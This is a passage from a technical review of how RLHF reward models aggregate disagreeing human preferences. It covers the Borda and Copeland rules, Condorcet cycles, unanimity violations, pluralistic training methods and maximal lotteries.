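2. The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$. If $r(y)$ rises slightly, the loss on the pair $y,z$ therefore changes at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)$, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
3. At the minimum, these rates add up to zero for every response, so
$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$
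4. Add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides. The left side is now $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ includes every response. This function is the same for all responses and always rises with $t$, so the response with the larger right side has the higher score.

The right side in step 3 is the Borda score of $y$, which measures how often people prefer $y$ across all pairwise comparisons. Ranking options by this score is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. In a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the equation implies that the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total points.

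The derivation requires the loss to have a minimum at finite scores, but Butler points out that such a minimum may not exist. For example, if one response wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss. Procaccia and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the Borda count handles disagreement. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

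| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the highest Borda score, but blue is the first choice of three people out of five and the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three pairwise comparisons. With green's score set to 0, the best fit gives blue 1.24 and red 1.55, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do.

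Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a language model would show the same result. They generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly sampling two colours and a voter, fitted a reward model, and used it to train Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, to name its favourite colour. The trained model chose red almost every time. When they repeated the procedure without green, the model almost always chose blue. A method that trains on pairwise votes without a reward score gave blue in both cases. The data were artificial and the responses only one word long, but the experiment shows that the difference between voting rules can affect how a trained model behaves.

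How much a difference in scores changes the policy depends on the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds of choosing red over blue by about 21, even though their scores differ by only 0.305. Halpern and colleagues warn that weak penalties can magnify small errors in this way.

### Broad acceptability or majority support

Red could also be the right answer, since all five people rank it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over a narrow majority, so compromises do well and polarizing responses do badly. A company that offers one chatbot to everybody could reasonably want that. The classic criticism is that such a rule also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that many people love and many others dislike.

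The Borda count does not measure how strongly anyone feels. The two people who put blue last may detest it or barely mind it. Their rankings show only that green lies between red and blue, and that is enough to put red ahead. Under Luce's rule for a single chooser, a third option cannot have this kind of effect, but it can when one set of scores has to represent people who disagree. The result therefore depends on which other responses the annotators see. In RLHF, language models generate most of these responses, and nobody selects them to measure strength of feeling.

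Researchers do not seem to have chosen the Borda count deliberately. Procaccia and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with first pointing out its connection to RLHF in 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model would not necessarily avoid the Borda count. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as a more flexible alternative to Bradley-Terry. But a classifier that predicts whether a response will beat a randomly drawn rival estimates that response's average share of wins, which is its Borda score.

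Changing how developers prepare the data can matter more. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair of responses and discard the minority's judgements as noise. This changes the voting rule, because fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. The computation is no harder, but developers need several annotators for each pair.

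### Near-duplicate responses

Because a response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, adding copies of a response can change the winner. Suppose that 60% of people prefer blue to red, 85% prefer red to green, and 70% prefer blue to green. Adding up each colour's shares gives blue $0.60+0.70=1.30$ and red $0.40+0.85=1.25$, so blue wins. If we add a second shade of green that people can hardly tell from the first, blue's score rises to 2.00 and red's to 2.10, so red wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

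Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues explain that the models' responses tend to cluster around a few answers, differing in wording, order or length. Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to find. The number of paraphrases of an answer depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, so the learned scores can depend on those choices too.

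Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates and proposed a weighted loss that is not. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of that space for which $y$ is the nearest response in the dataset, so responses in a crowded region have small weights. The loss becomes

$$-\sum_{y\neq z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

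where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the scores finite. If the two greens share the weight that the single green had, blue's total returns to 1.30 and red's to 1.25.

In a case study with responses to a single prompt, Procaccia and colleagues used language models as annotators and compared one dataset with another that contained extra near-copies. The copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. Weighting needs no further human judgements, but somebody must decide how to measure similarity. A blunt refusal and a gentle one might count as copies if the measure is based on topic, but not if it is based on tone.

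### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every third option and wins the direct comparison, so it has the higher Borda score. A reward model lacks this guarantee because all its scores come from the same parameters.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version of the problem. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of features $x_y$, such as the numbers that a language model produces just before its final layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot x_y$, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Each voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with weights of their own. If $n_{a\succ b}$ voters prefer $a$ to $b$, training minimizes

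$$\sum_{a\neq b}n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big).$$

Ge and colleagues' theorem applies to any loss function $\ell$ that takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. For every such loss, there are features and voters for which training ranks some response $b$ above a response $a$, even though every voter prefers $a$. The Bradley-Terry loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$, meets these conditions. Ge and colleagues say they focused on convex losses because these are easy to optimize in practice, so the theorem does not settle whether a nonconvex loss would avoid the problem.

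*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a small example that has one voter, three responses and two features. The learned weights must have length 1, meaning their squares add up to 1. The result below is for a voter with weights $(0.5, 1)$.

| Response | Features | Voter's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
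| B | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers B to C, but the learned weights, about $(1.00, 0.06)$, put C ahead of B. Response A differs from B and C by at least one unit in the first feature, so putting weight on that feature reduces the loss in two of the three comparisons. B and C are so close that reversing them adds little to the loss. The learned weights have a total loss of 1.34. The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, get every comparison right but have a loss of 1.68.

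Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. Comparisons with large feature differences, or in directions that occur often in the data, have more influence over how training uses it. Without the limit, a single voter would cause no trouble, because training could enlarge the weights until all three comparisons were right by a wide margin. When voters disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because a large gap in scores on a disputed comparison is expensive for whichever side loses. In Ge and colleagues' proof, two groups of voters rank six responses and disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. Those 14 pairs determine the weights, and the weights reverse the one pair on which everybody agrees. (The published proof gives a wrong value for one group's weights, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, confirm that a corrected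 value establishes the result.)

Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, which limits how often this problem can matter in ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy think it is more relevant when developers train on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In their analysis, each principle acts as a voter, and a reward model could score one response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

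Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Two features and three voters are enough. However, they fix the degree or width first and then construct a set of responses on which unanimity fails, using more responses for larger networks. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models, but neither the proofs nor the conjecture establishes how often a reward model with billions of parameters would violate unanimity.

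More detailed features can also make preferences harder to fit with a single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. The first measures the information lost when different responses have the same features, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second measures disagreement that no single score can fit, such as a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It tends to grow with more detail, because a model that can tell more responses apart has more conflicting comparisons to fit. In tests on artificial data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

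### Repairs and what they cost

Ge and colleagues proved that majority labels do not solve the problem when the reward must be linear, since any rule that uses only the direction of each majority can still violate unanimity. Their repair adapts the Copeland rule and fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. Checking this requires solving linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved by fast methods. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods.

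Hollender and Kraiczy's fix changes the data and keeps the standard loss. They proved that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, and if at least two voters want different things. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not worked out how many would be enough. They report no experiments.

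The repaired rule can still go against a majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should always follow one. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% want another, majority rule gives the first group everything, and a shift of two percentage points reverses the outcome. A rule that moves gradually between the two directions may be preferable.

Nasipuri and colleagues published a repair in October 2026 that requires solving only one linear program. Its constraints make the preferred response outscore the other by a small margin in every unanimous pair, and in as many majority pairs as cycles allow. Where the features make this impossible, the program adjusts the scores of individual responses as little as possible. A second version also penalizes pairs that the weights alone would get wrong, because a new response has no adjustment and its score depends only on the weights.

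They tested both versions on data from an experiment in machine-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features per statement. The percentages are the share of pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
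| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |
| Linear program, smallest adjustments | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Linear program, errors also penalized | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |

The Bradley-Terry fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible also occurs with real rankings. The fit went against a majority much more often, in more than a fifth of the other pairs.

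The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured it on the same comparisons they used to fit the weights. With 768 features and roughly 3,000 pairs, a method designed to avoid reversals can do well on those pairs without predicting new preferences any better. The timings also deserve little weight, since a logistic regression of this size normally takes far less than 50 minutes, but they do show that the linear program is practical at this scale. Nasipuri and colleagues did not use the repaired rewards to train a language model, so their results do not show whether its responses would change.

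## One reward model for people who disagree

Even a repaired reward model gives each response a single score, which has to represent the preferences of everyone who will use the system. To produce that score, developers pool all the annotators' choices into one dataset and fit one model to it, as if the annotators were interchangeable.

Pooling saves money because any available annotator can judge any pair, nobody has to judge enough pairs to support a model of their own, and the company has only one model to train, test and run. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) cites the computation needed to fine-tune a model for every group as the reason to look for one that suits all groups. According to *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), developers also pick annotators with similar backgrounds, because such people agree more often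 and their labels are less noisy. These explanations come from later researchers, not from the developers. Apart from cost, a single standard is reasonable where people mostly agree, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) allows that safety may be such a case.

InstructGPT's reward model did not account for differences between contractors, even though there should have been plenty of data for comparing their individual tastes. The contractors ranked responses to more than 800 prompts each on average, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for who made a choice.

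### What pooled choices can reveal

Like the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors, an even vote between a short and a long answer has two possible explanations. Either everyone picks at random, or half the voters always want short answers and half always want long ones. Now suppose each person makes this choice for two different questions.

| Population | Short both times | One of each | Long both times |
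|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Split | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Half the choices on each question still go to the short answer, but the link between a person's two choices tells the populations apart.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes two recent results that generalize this. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the responses' features, with weights that differ between people. One comparison per person cannot distinguish people who are indifferent from a population that is evenly split. Under some further structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of types. In a related model, asking people for the best of three responses has much the same effect. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

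These results depend on people's tastes carrying over from one question to another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that preferences vary with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Someone who wants short answers about recipes and long ones about medicine could look indifferent in the table above. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some apparent disagreement may come from people who had to pick one of two options when neither fit their view.

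*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices are not even enough to determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 80% of people score response A one point above B, and the other 20% score it five points below. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins about 59% of comparisons, the same share as if everyone scored it 0.35 points above B. But in the divided population, B's average reward is 0.2 points higher than A's. The shares match because the formula's curve flattens out, so a five-point preference moves the chance of a choice only about twice as far from 50% as a one-point preference does.

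An average can also hide poor results for small groups of real annotators. *MixDPO* (2026) reports the margin by which a small Llama model, trained on pooled choices, favoured the responses people had preferred. In two datasets, this margin varied widely with annotators' education level and tended to be below average for the groups that contributed the fewest comparisons.

### Sums, products and the worst-off

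Knowing the mix of preferences does not settle how to weigh them. Halpern and colleagues' survey compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sum is the same, so a designer who maximizes total utility has no reason to prefer either. Nash welfare, the product of utilities, is higher for the first response. With two people, it is $2\times 2=4$ rather than $3\times 1=3$.

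Both rules belong to a family that Xiong and Singh take from social choice theory. With $N$ equally weighted people or groups and positive rewards $r_i$, it is

$$W_p=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

The first response has $W_p=2$ for every $p$. The unequal response also has $W_p=2$ at $p=1$, where the formula is an ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the product rule and the unequal response's value falls to 1.73. Its value is 1.5 at $p=-1$ and approaches 1, the utility of the worst-off half, as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The choice of $p$ therefore determines how much inequality to accept in return for a higher total.

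The sum has a practical advantage with preference data. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes neither their choices nor the ranking by sum, but it can change the ranking by product. Suppose one response scores 2 with each of two people, and another scores 4 with one and 1 with the other. Both products are 4. After adding 10 to every score, the products are 144 and 154, so the second response ranks higher. Anyone who uses the product must therefore decide what counts as zero on each person's scale. Xiong and Singh do this by assuming that every reward has the same known average under some base policy.

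A sum also takes less computation to optimize. A simple formula combines the best policies for the separate rewards into the best policy for their sum. The formula fails for other values of $p$, and Xiong and Singh write that the only earlier method for those values required retraining whenever the aggregation changed. Their own method breaks the problem into a series of sums, so computation is less of an obstacle than it was.

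### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) chose the far end of this family. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then refits each reward model to its own annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the policy, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward. Developers must know which comparisons came from the same person and train one reward model per group, but they run only one policy.

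In a first test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF trained GPT-2 to write positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF trained it to write positive, short ones. However, the two preferences did not conflict, since each group cared little about the trait the other wanted.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model's accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

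Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the policies' win rates for three pairs of groups. Group A is the majority wherever the sizes differ.

| Training | Pair 1, A / B | Pair 2, A / B | Pair 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
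| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the ten-to-one model. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its groups from an equal mix of users, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, group B gained 8 points in one pair and 2 to 3 in the other two. Group A also did slightly better, and it lost at most about one point against any of the single-reward models, including those trained on ratios of two and six to one. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance alone could shift a win rate by several points, though the direction was the same in all three pairs. The preferences and the judgments of the answers also didn't come from real people.

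A later method by Chidambaram and colleagues avoids making one policy satisfy everyone. As *BA-DPO* (2026) describes it, developers train a policy for each inferred type of annotator and pick one at random to answer each prompt. They set the probabilities to minimize the largest regret of any type, where regret is how far a type falls short of what it could have had. This requires storing and running several policies.

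Developers who already know the groups don't need to infer them. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply worst-group training directly to people's choices. (Their method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to DeepSeek's GRPO.) They tested it on Google's Gemma-2B model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each run took three to five hours on one machine. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

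Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the underlying model, which was already worse at predicting answers from the two worst-served countries. Group size does not seem to have been the main problem. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, those two were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. China had the least and did comparatively well. In the paper's artificial tests, where groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's examples more weight did almost as well as the new method.

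The researchers warn that protecting the worst-off group can lower the average, and they offer a setting that mixes the two goals, but they do not report how much the average fell in the five-country test. The test also involved less conflict than it might seem to. Each prompt named the country, so one model could give Nigeria and Japan different answers. And the researchers labelled each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which treated everyone in that country as a single group.

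### Several reward models, or one for each person

Calibrated ensembles, the proposal of Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, require neither group labels nor annotators' identities. They use a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. If 60% of annotators prefer response $y$ to $z$, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should score $y$ higher. With $k$ reward models $r_j$ and weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one, the predicted share is

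$$\hat p(y\succ z)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(z)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Finding an ensemble that matches every share exactly is NP-hard, even for a single prompt. An approximate match is much easier. Halpern and colleagues proved that an ensemble with an average squared error of $\epsilon$ needs only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ reward models. In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train each later one on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition. Training time grows in proportion to the number of reward models. The data must include several people's judgements of each pair.

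They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, two to four reward models had a lower error than any single one could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. For a pair that divides people 60 to 40, a single reward model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of $0.4^2=0.16$, while two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can have none. But this comparison assumes that each reward model always takes one side. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, by scoring one response 0.41 points above the other. What the ensemble adds is a set of distinct viewpoints, each of which can be used to train its own policy. A product could then show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random.

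These viewpoints may not belong to anyone, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same vote shares. If everyone is indifferent between two responses and the vote splits 50–50, an ensemble that matches the vote will represent them as two opposing camps. Without voters' identities, Halpern and colleagues could not measure whether any minority was better off. They compared how the reward models ranked responses and did not train the separate policies. They also defined calibration by those rankings rather than by how finished policies behave, a choice they call "primarily motivated by tractability". Tractability therefore shaped this alternative to pooling as well.

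Personalization goes further and gives each user a separate reward. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole model, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey share most of the work between users. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, is one of those that build each person's reward from common components:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y).$$

The components $r_k$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to user $u$. With five components, developers need to estimate only five numbers for a new user, which they can do from a handful of choices. A small add-on to a shared language model can then adapt its answers to that person. But a user who cares about something that none of the components captures will still get a poor fit, and this is more likely for someone with unusual tastes.

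Personalization removes the need for compromise only when an answer concerns nobody but the user. It doesn't help with a summary of a dispute that both sides will read. The survey warns that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues give this risk as one reason to prefer a few reward models over one for each person.

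### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues argue that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse values, tractable, and robust to attacks and changed conditions all at once. They call this the "alignment trilemma." They count a system as tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They estimate that representing the world's population takes 10 million to 100 million samples, and they say developers now collect 1,000 to 10,000.

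Their definition of representativeness does not match this ambition. If $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on policy $\pi$, and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate from the reward model, the policy is $\epsilon$-representative when

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_{h}\big[V_h(\pi)\big]-\hat V(\pi)\,\Big|\le\epsilon.$$

The first term is an average over people, so using the definition means accepting averaging as the right way to combine their values. The definition measures only the accuracy of an estimate, not whom the policy serves. If 90% of people value a policy at 1 and 10% value it at 0, an estimate of 0.9 makes the policy perfectly representative, however badly it treats the minority. A policy that everyone values at 0 is also perfectly representative if the estimate is 0.

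Estimating an average does not normally require more people when the population is larger. If values lie between 0 and 1, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality says that a random sample of

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

people gives an average within $\epsilon$ of the truth, except with probability $\alpha$. For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of one in a thousand, that is about 38,000 people, whether the population is a million or eight billion. If each person could rate a million policies, about 107,000 people would be enough to estimate all the averages that accurately at once.

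Sahoo and colleagues' bound on computation has a similar problem. They state that a system both representative and robust needs on the order of $\kappa\,2^{d}/(\epsilon^2 n\,\delta)$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe the context, $n$ is the size of the population, $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure and $\kappa$ is a further factor. Since $n$ is in the denominator, doubling the population halves the bound, although they argue that large populations make the problem harder. The large factor is $2^d$, which one would expect if every combination of circumstances required separate treatment. Learning can avoid this when circumstances have something in common. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that the data needed to check an ensemble's calibration grows only slightly faster than $d$. Their result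 does not cover attacks, so it leaves open how many resources robustness would require.

A weaker version of the trilemma still holds. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a random sample, but Sahoo and colleagues describe annotators as mostly Western, educated and relatively rich. Collecting more judgements from the same kind of people would not correct that bias. A designer who wants to know how each group fares also needs more than a single average. Measuring 200 countries separately, at 38,000 people each, would take 7.6 million people, close to the low end of Sahoo and colleagues' estimate. But the number needed grows with how many groups someone decides to distinguish, regardless of the groups' size.

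Representing minorities can also conflict with protection against bad data. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives unreliable ones less weight. On a dataset of real human disagreement, it raised a Llama 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chatbot answers, from 36.7 to 41.1. The method rated most annotators as reliable and discounted a sizeable minority. A language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval 2, so the higher score does not show whether the discounted people were careless or simply wanted something different. MaxMin-RLHF has the opposite weakness, because a few saboteurs who consistently chose harmful answers could form their own group and, as the worst-off group, direct the training. Developers could not distinguish them from a sincere minority by their choices alone, and would have to find out who they were or why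 they chose as they did.

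## Training on pairwise votes without a reward score

The methods for divided populations still give each response a score, whether they use one reward model or several. Scores put responses in order, so if A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, A scores higher than C. A group's majority preferences do not always form such an order, even when every member's do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people and three colours.

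| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Every colour loses one contest, two votes to one. Such cycles are called Condorcet cycles, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in the eighteenth century.

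Each colour gets three of the six votes in its two contests, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, but the actual split is two to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably give one colour a slightly higher reward, and the policy would then favour that colour even though it is no better than the others.

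### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores puts the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Whenever there is a longer cycle, there is also a cycle of three, so it is enough to check for cycles of three.

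The probability of a cycle depends on how people's rankings are assumed to be distributed. If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues got about 6% when they instead drew at random the share of a population that holds each ranking. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three people rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. A bound of the same form holds when some responses are more popular than others, if everyone draws a ranking independently from the same Luce model and the responses' strengths stay within fixed limits.

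Under the Luce assumption, the share of a large population that prefers one response to another is exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so a single set of scores would fit the population's combined votes. The theorem shows that three or five annotators will still produce cycles if they rank enough responses. This happens because a small panel is a noisy sample and, with many responses, some have nearly equal strengths. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people's values conflict in a way that no score could represent.

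A cycle among mediocre responses matters little if one response, called a Condorcet winner, beats each of the others. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so a winner is about ten times less likely with 100 times as many responses.

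Measurements of cycles in human preference data are scarce. One likely reason is that a cycle shows up only if people compare all three pairs among the same three responses, which seldom happens in reward model training data. Liu and colleagues cite one study as evidence that cycles occur in practice, and it dates from 2001, well before today's chatbots. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and a subject counted if any of 20 possible trios of measures produced a cycle.

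### Cycles in language models' own choices

Language models often replace people as annotators, and their choices can also form cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each of these four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders.

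Besides ruling out cycles, the Bradley-Terry formula requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of the first two choices. Any formula that gives each item one score plus independent noise has the same requirement. Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for any such formula to explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Significant violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

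Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings. A formula with several orderings often predicted new choices better than a formula with only one. However, the violations also appeared when the models compared city populations, which have a correct order, so at least some violations are mistakes rather than signs of competing values.

According to *ELSPR* (2025), model judges tend to produce cyclic preferences when the responses are almost equally good or when each is better in a different respect. A judge that prefers whichever response wins on two of three qualities can produce the same cycle as Ana, Bob and Carla, with the three qualities in place of the three voters. A developer who uses a model as an annotator may therefore get labels that no score can fit, even on questions where people would agree.

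### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

When every colour loses to some other colour, a chatbot can still name each of them part of the time. A lottery is a set of probabilities over responses, which is also what a policy provides for a single prompt. Kreweras proposed a rule for choosing a lottery in 1965, and Fishburn later developed it. For two responses $y$ and $z$, let

$$M(y,z)=P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)$$

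be the margin by which people prefer $y$. A maximal lottery $p$ is one that satisfies

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every response } z.$$

If a rival always gives the same response, people prefer the lottery's response at least as often as the rival's, whichever response the rival picks.

In the example, every margin is $+\tfrac13$ or $-\tfrac13$. Against a rival that always answers red, the lottery gains when it picks green and loses when it picks blue, so the condition is $p_{\text{green}}\ge p_{\text{blue}}$. A rival that always answers blue gives $p_{\text{red}}\ge p_{\text{green}}$, and one that always answers green gives $p_{\text{blue}}\ge p_{\text{red}}$. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the lottery picks each colour a third of the time.

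Unequal majorities change the probabilities. Suppose 60% of people prefer red to blue, 60% prefer blue to green, and 70% prefer green to red. The lottery is then 25% red, 50% blue and 25% green. Blue gets the largest share, even though green wins by the largest majority, because a rival who always said green would do well against red, and only blue beats green.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, as it does with blue in the earlier example with five people. Liu and colleagues argue that this approach can preserve minority preferences, but it can do so only when there is no Condorcet winner. When there are only two responses, the larger group always gets its choice, however narrow its majority. Maximal lotteries therefore follow majority rule instead of favoring broadly acceptable responses as the Borda count does, and they randomize only when majorities contradict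 one another.

They also handle duplicates better, since adding an exact copy of a response does not change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change it, no matter how close the copy is.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A computer can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming when there are few responses. A language model can write far more responses than anyone could list, so developers have to approximate the lottery by training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this, developed at Google DeepMind.

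They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to score each response separately. With enough data, its estimate for a pair, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, doesn't depend on which other responses annotators saw.

The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

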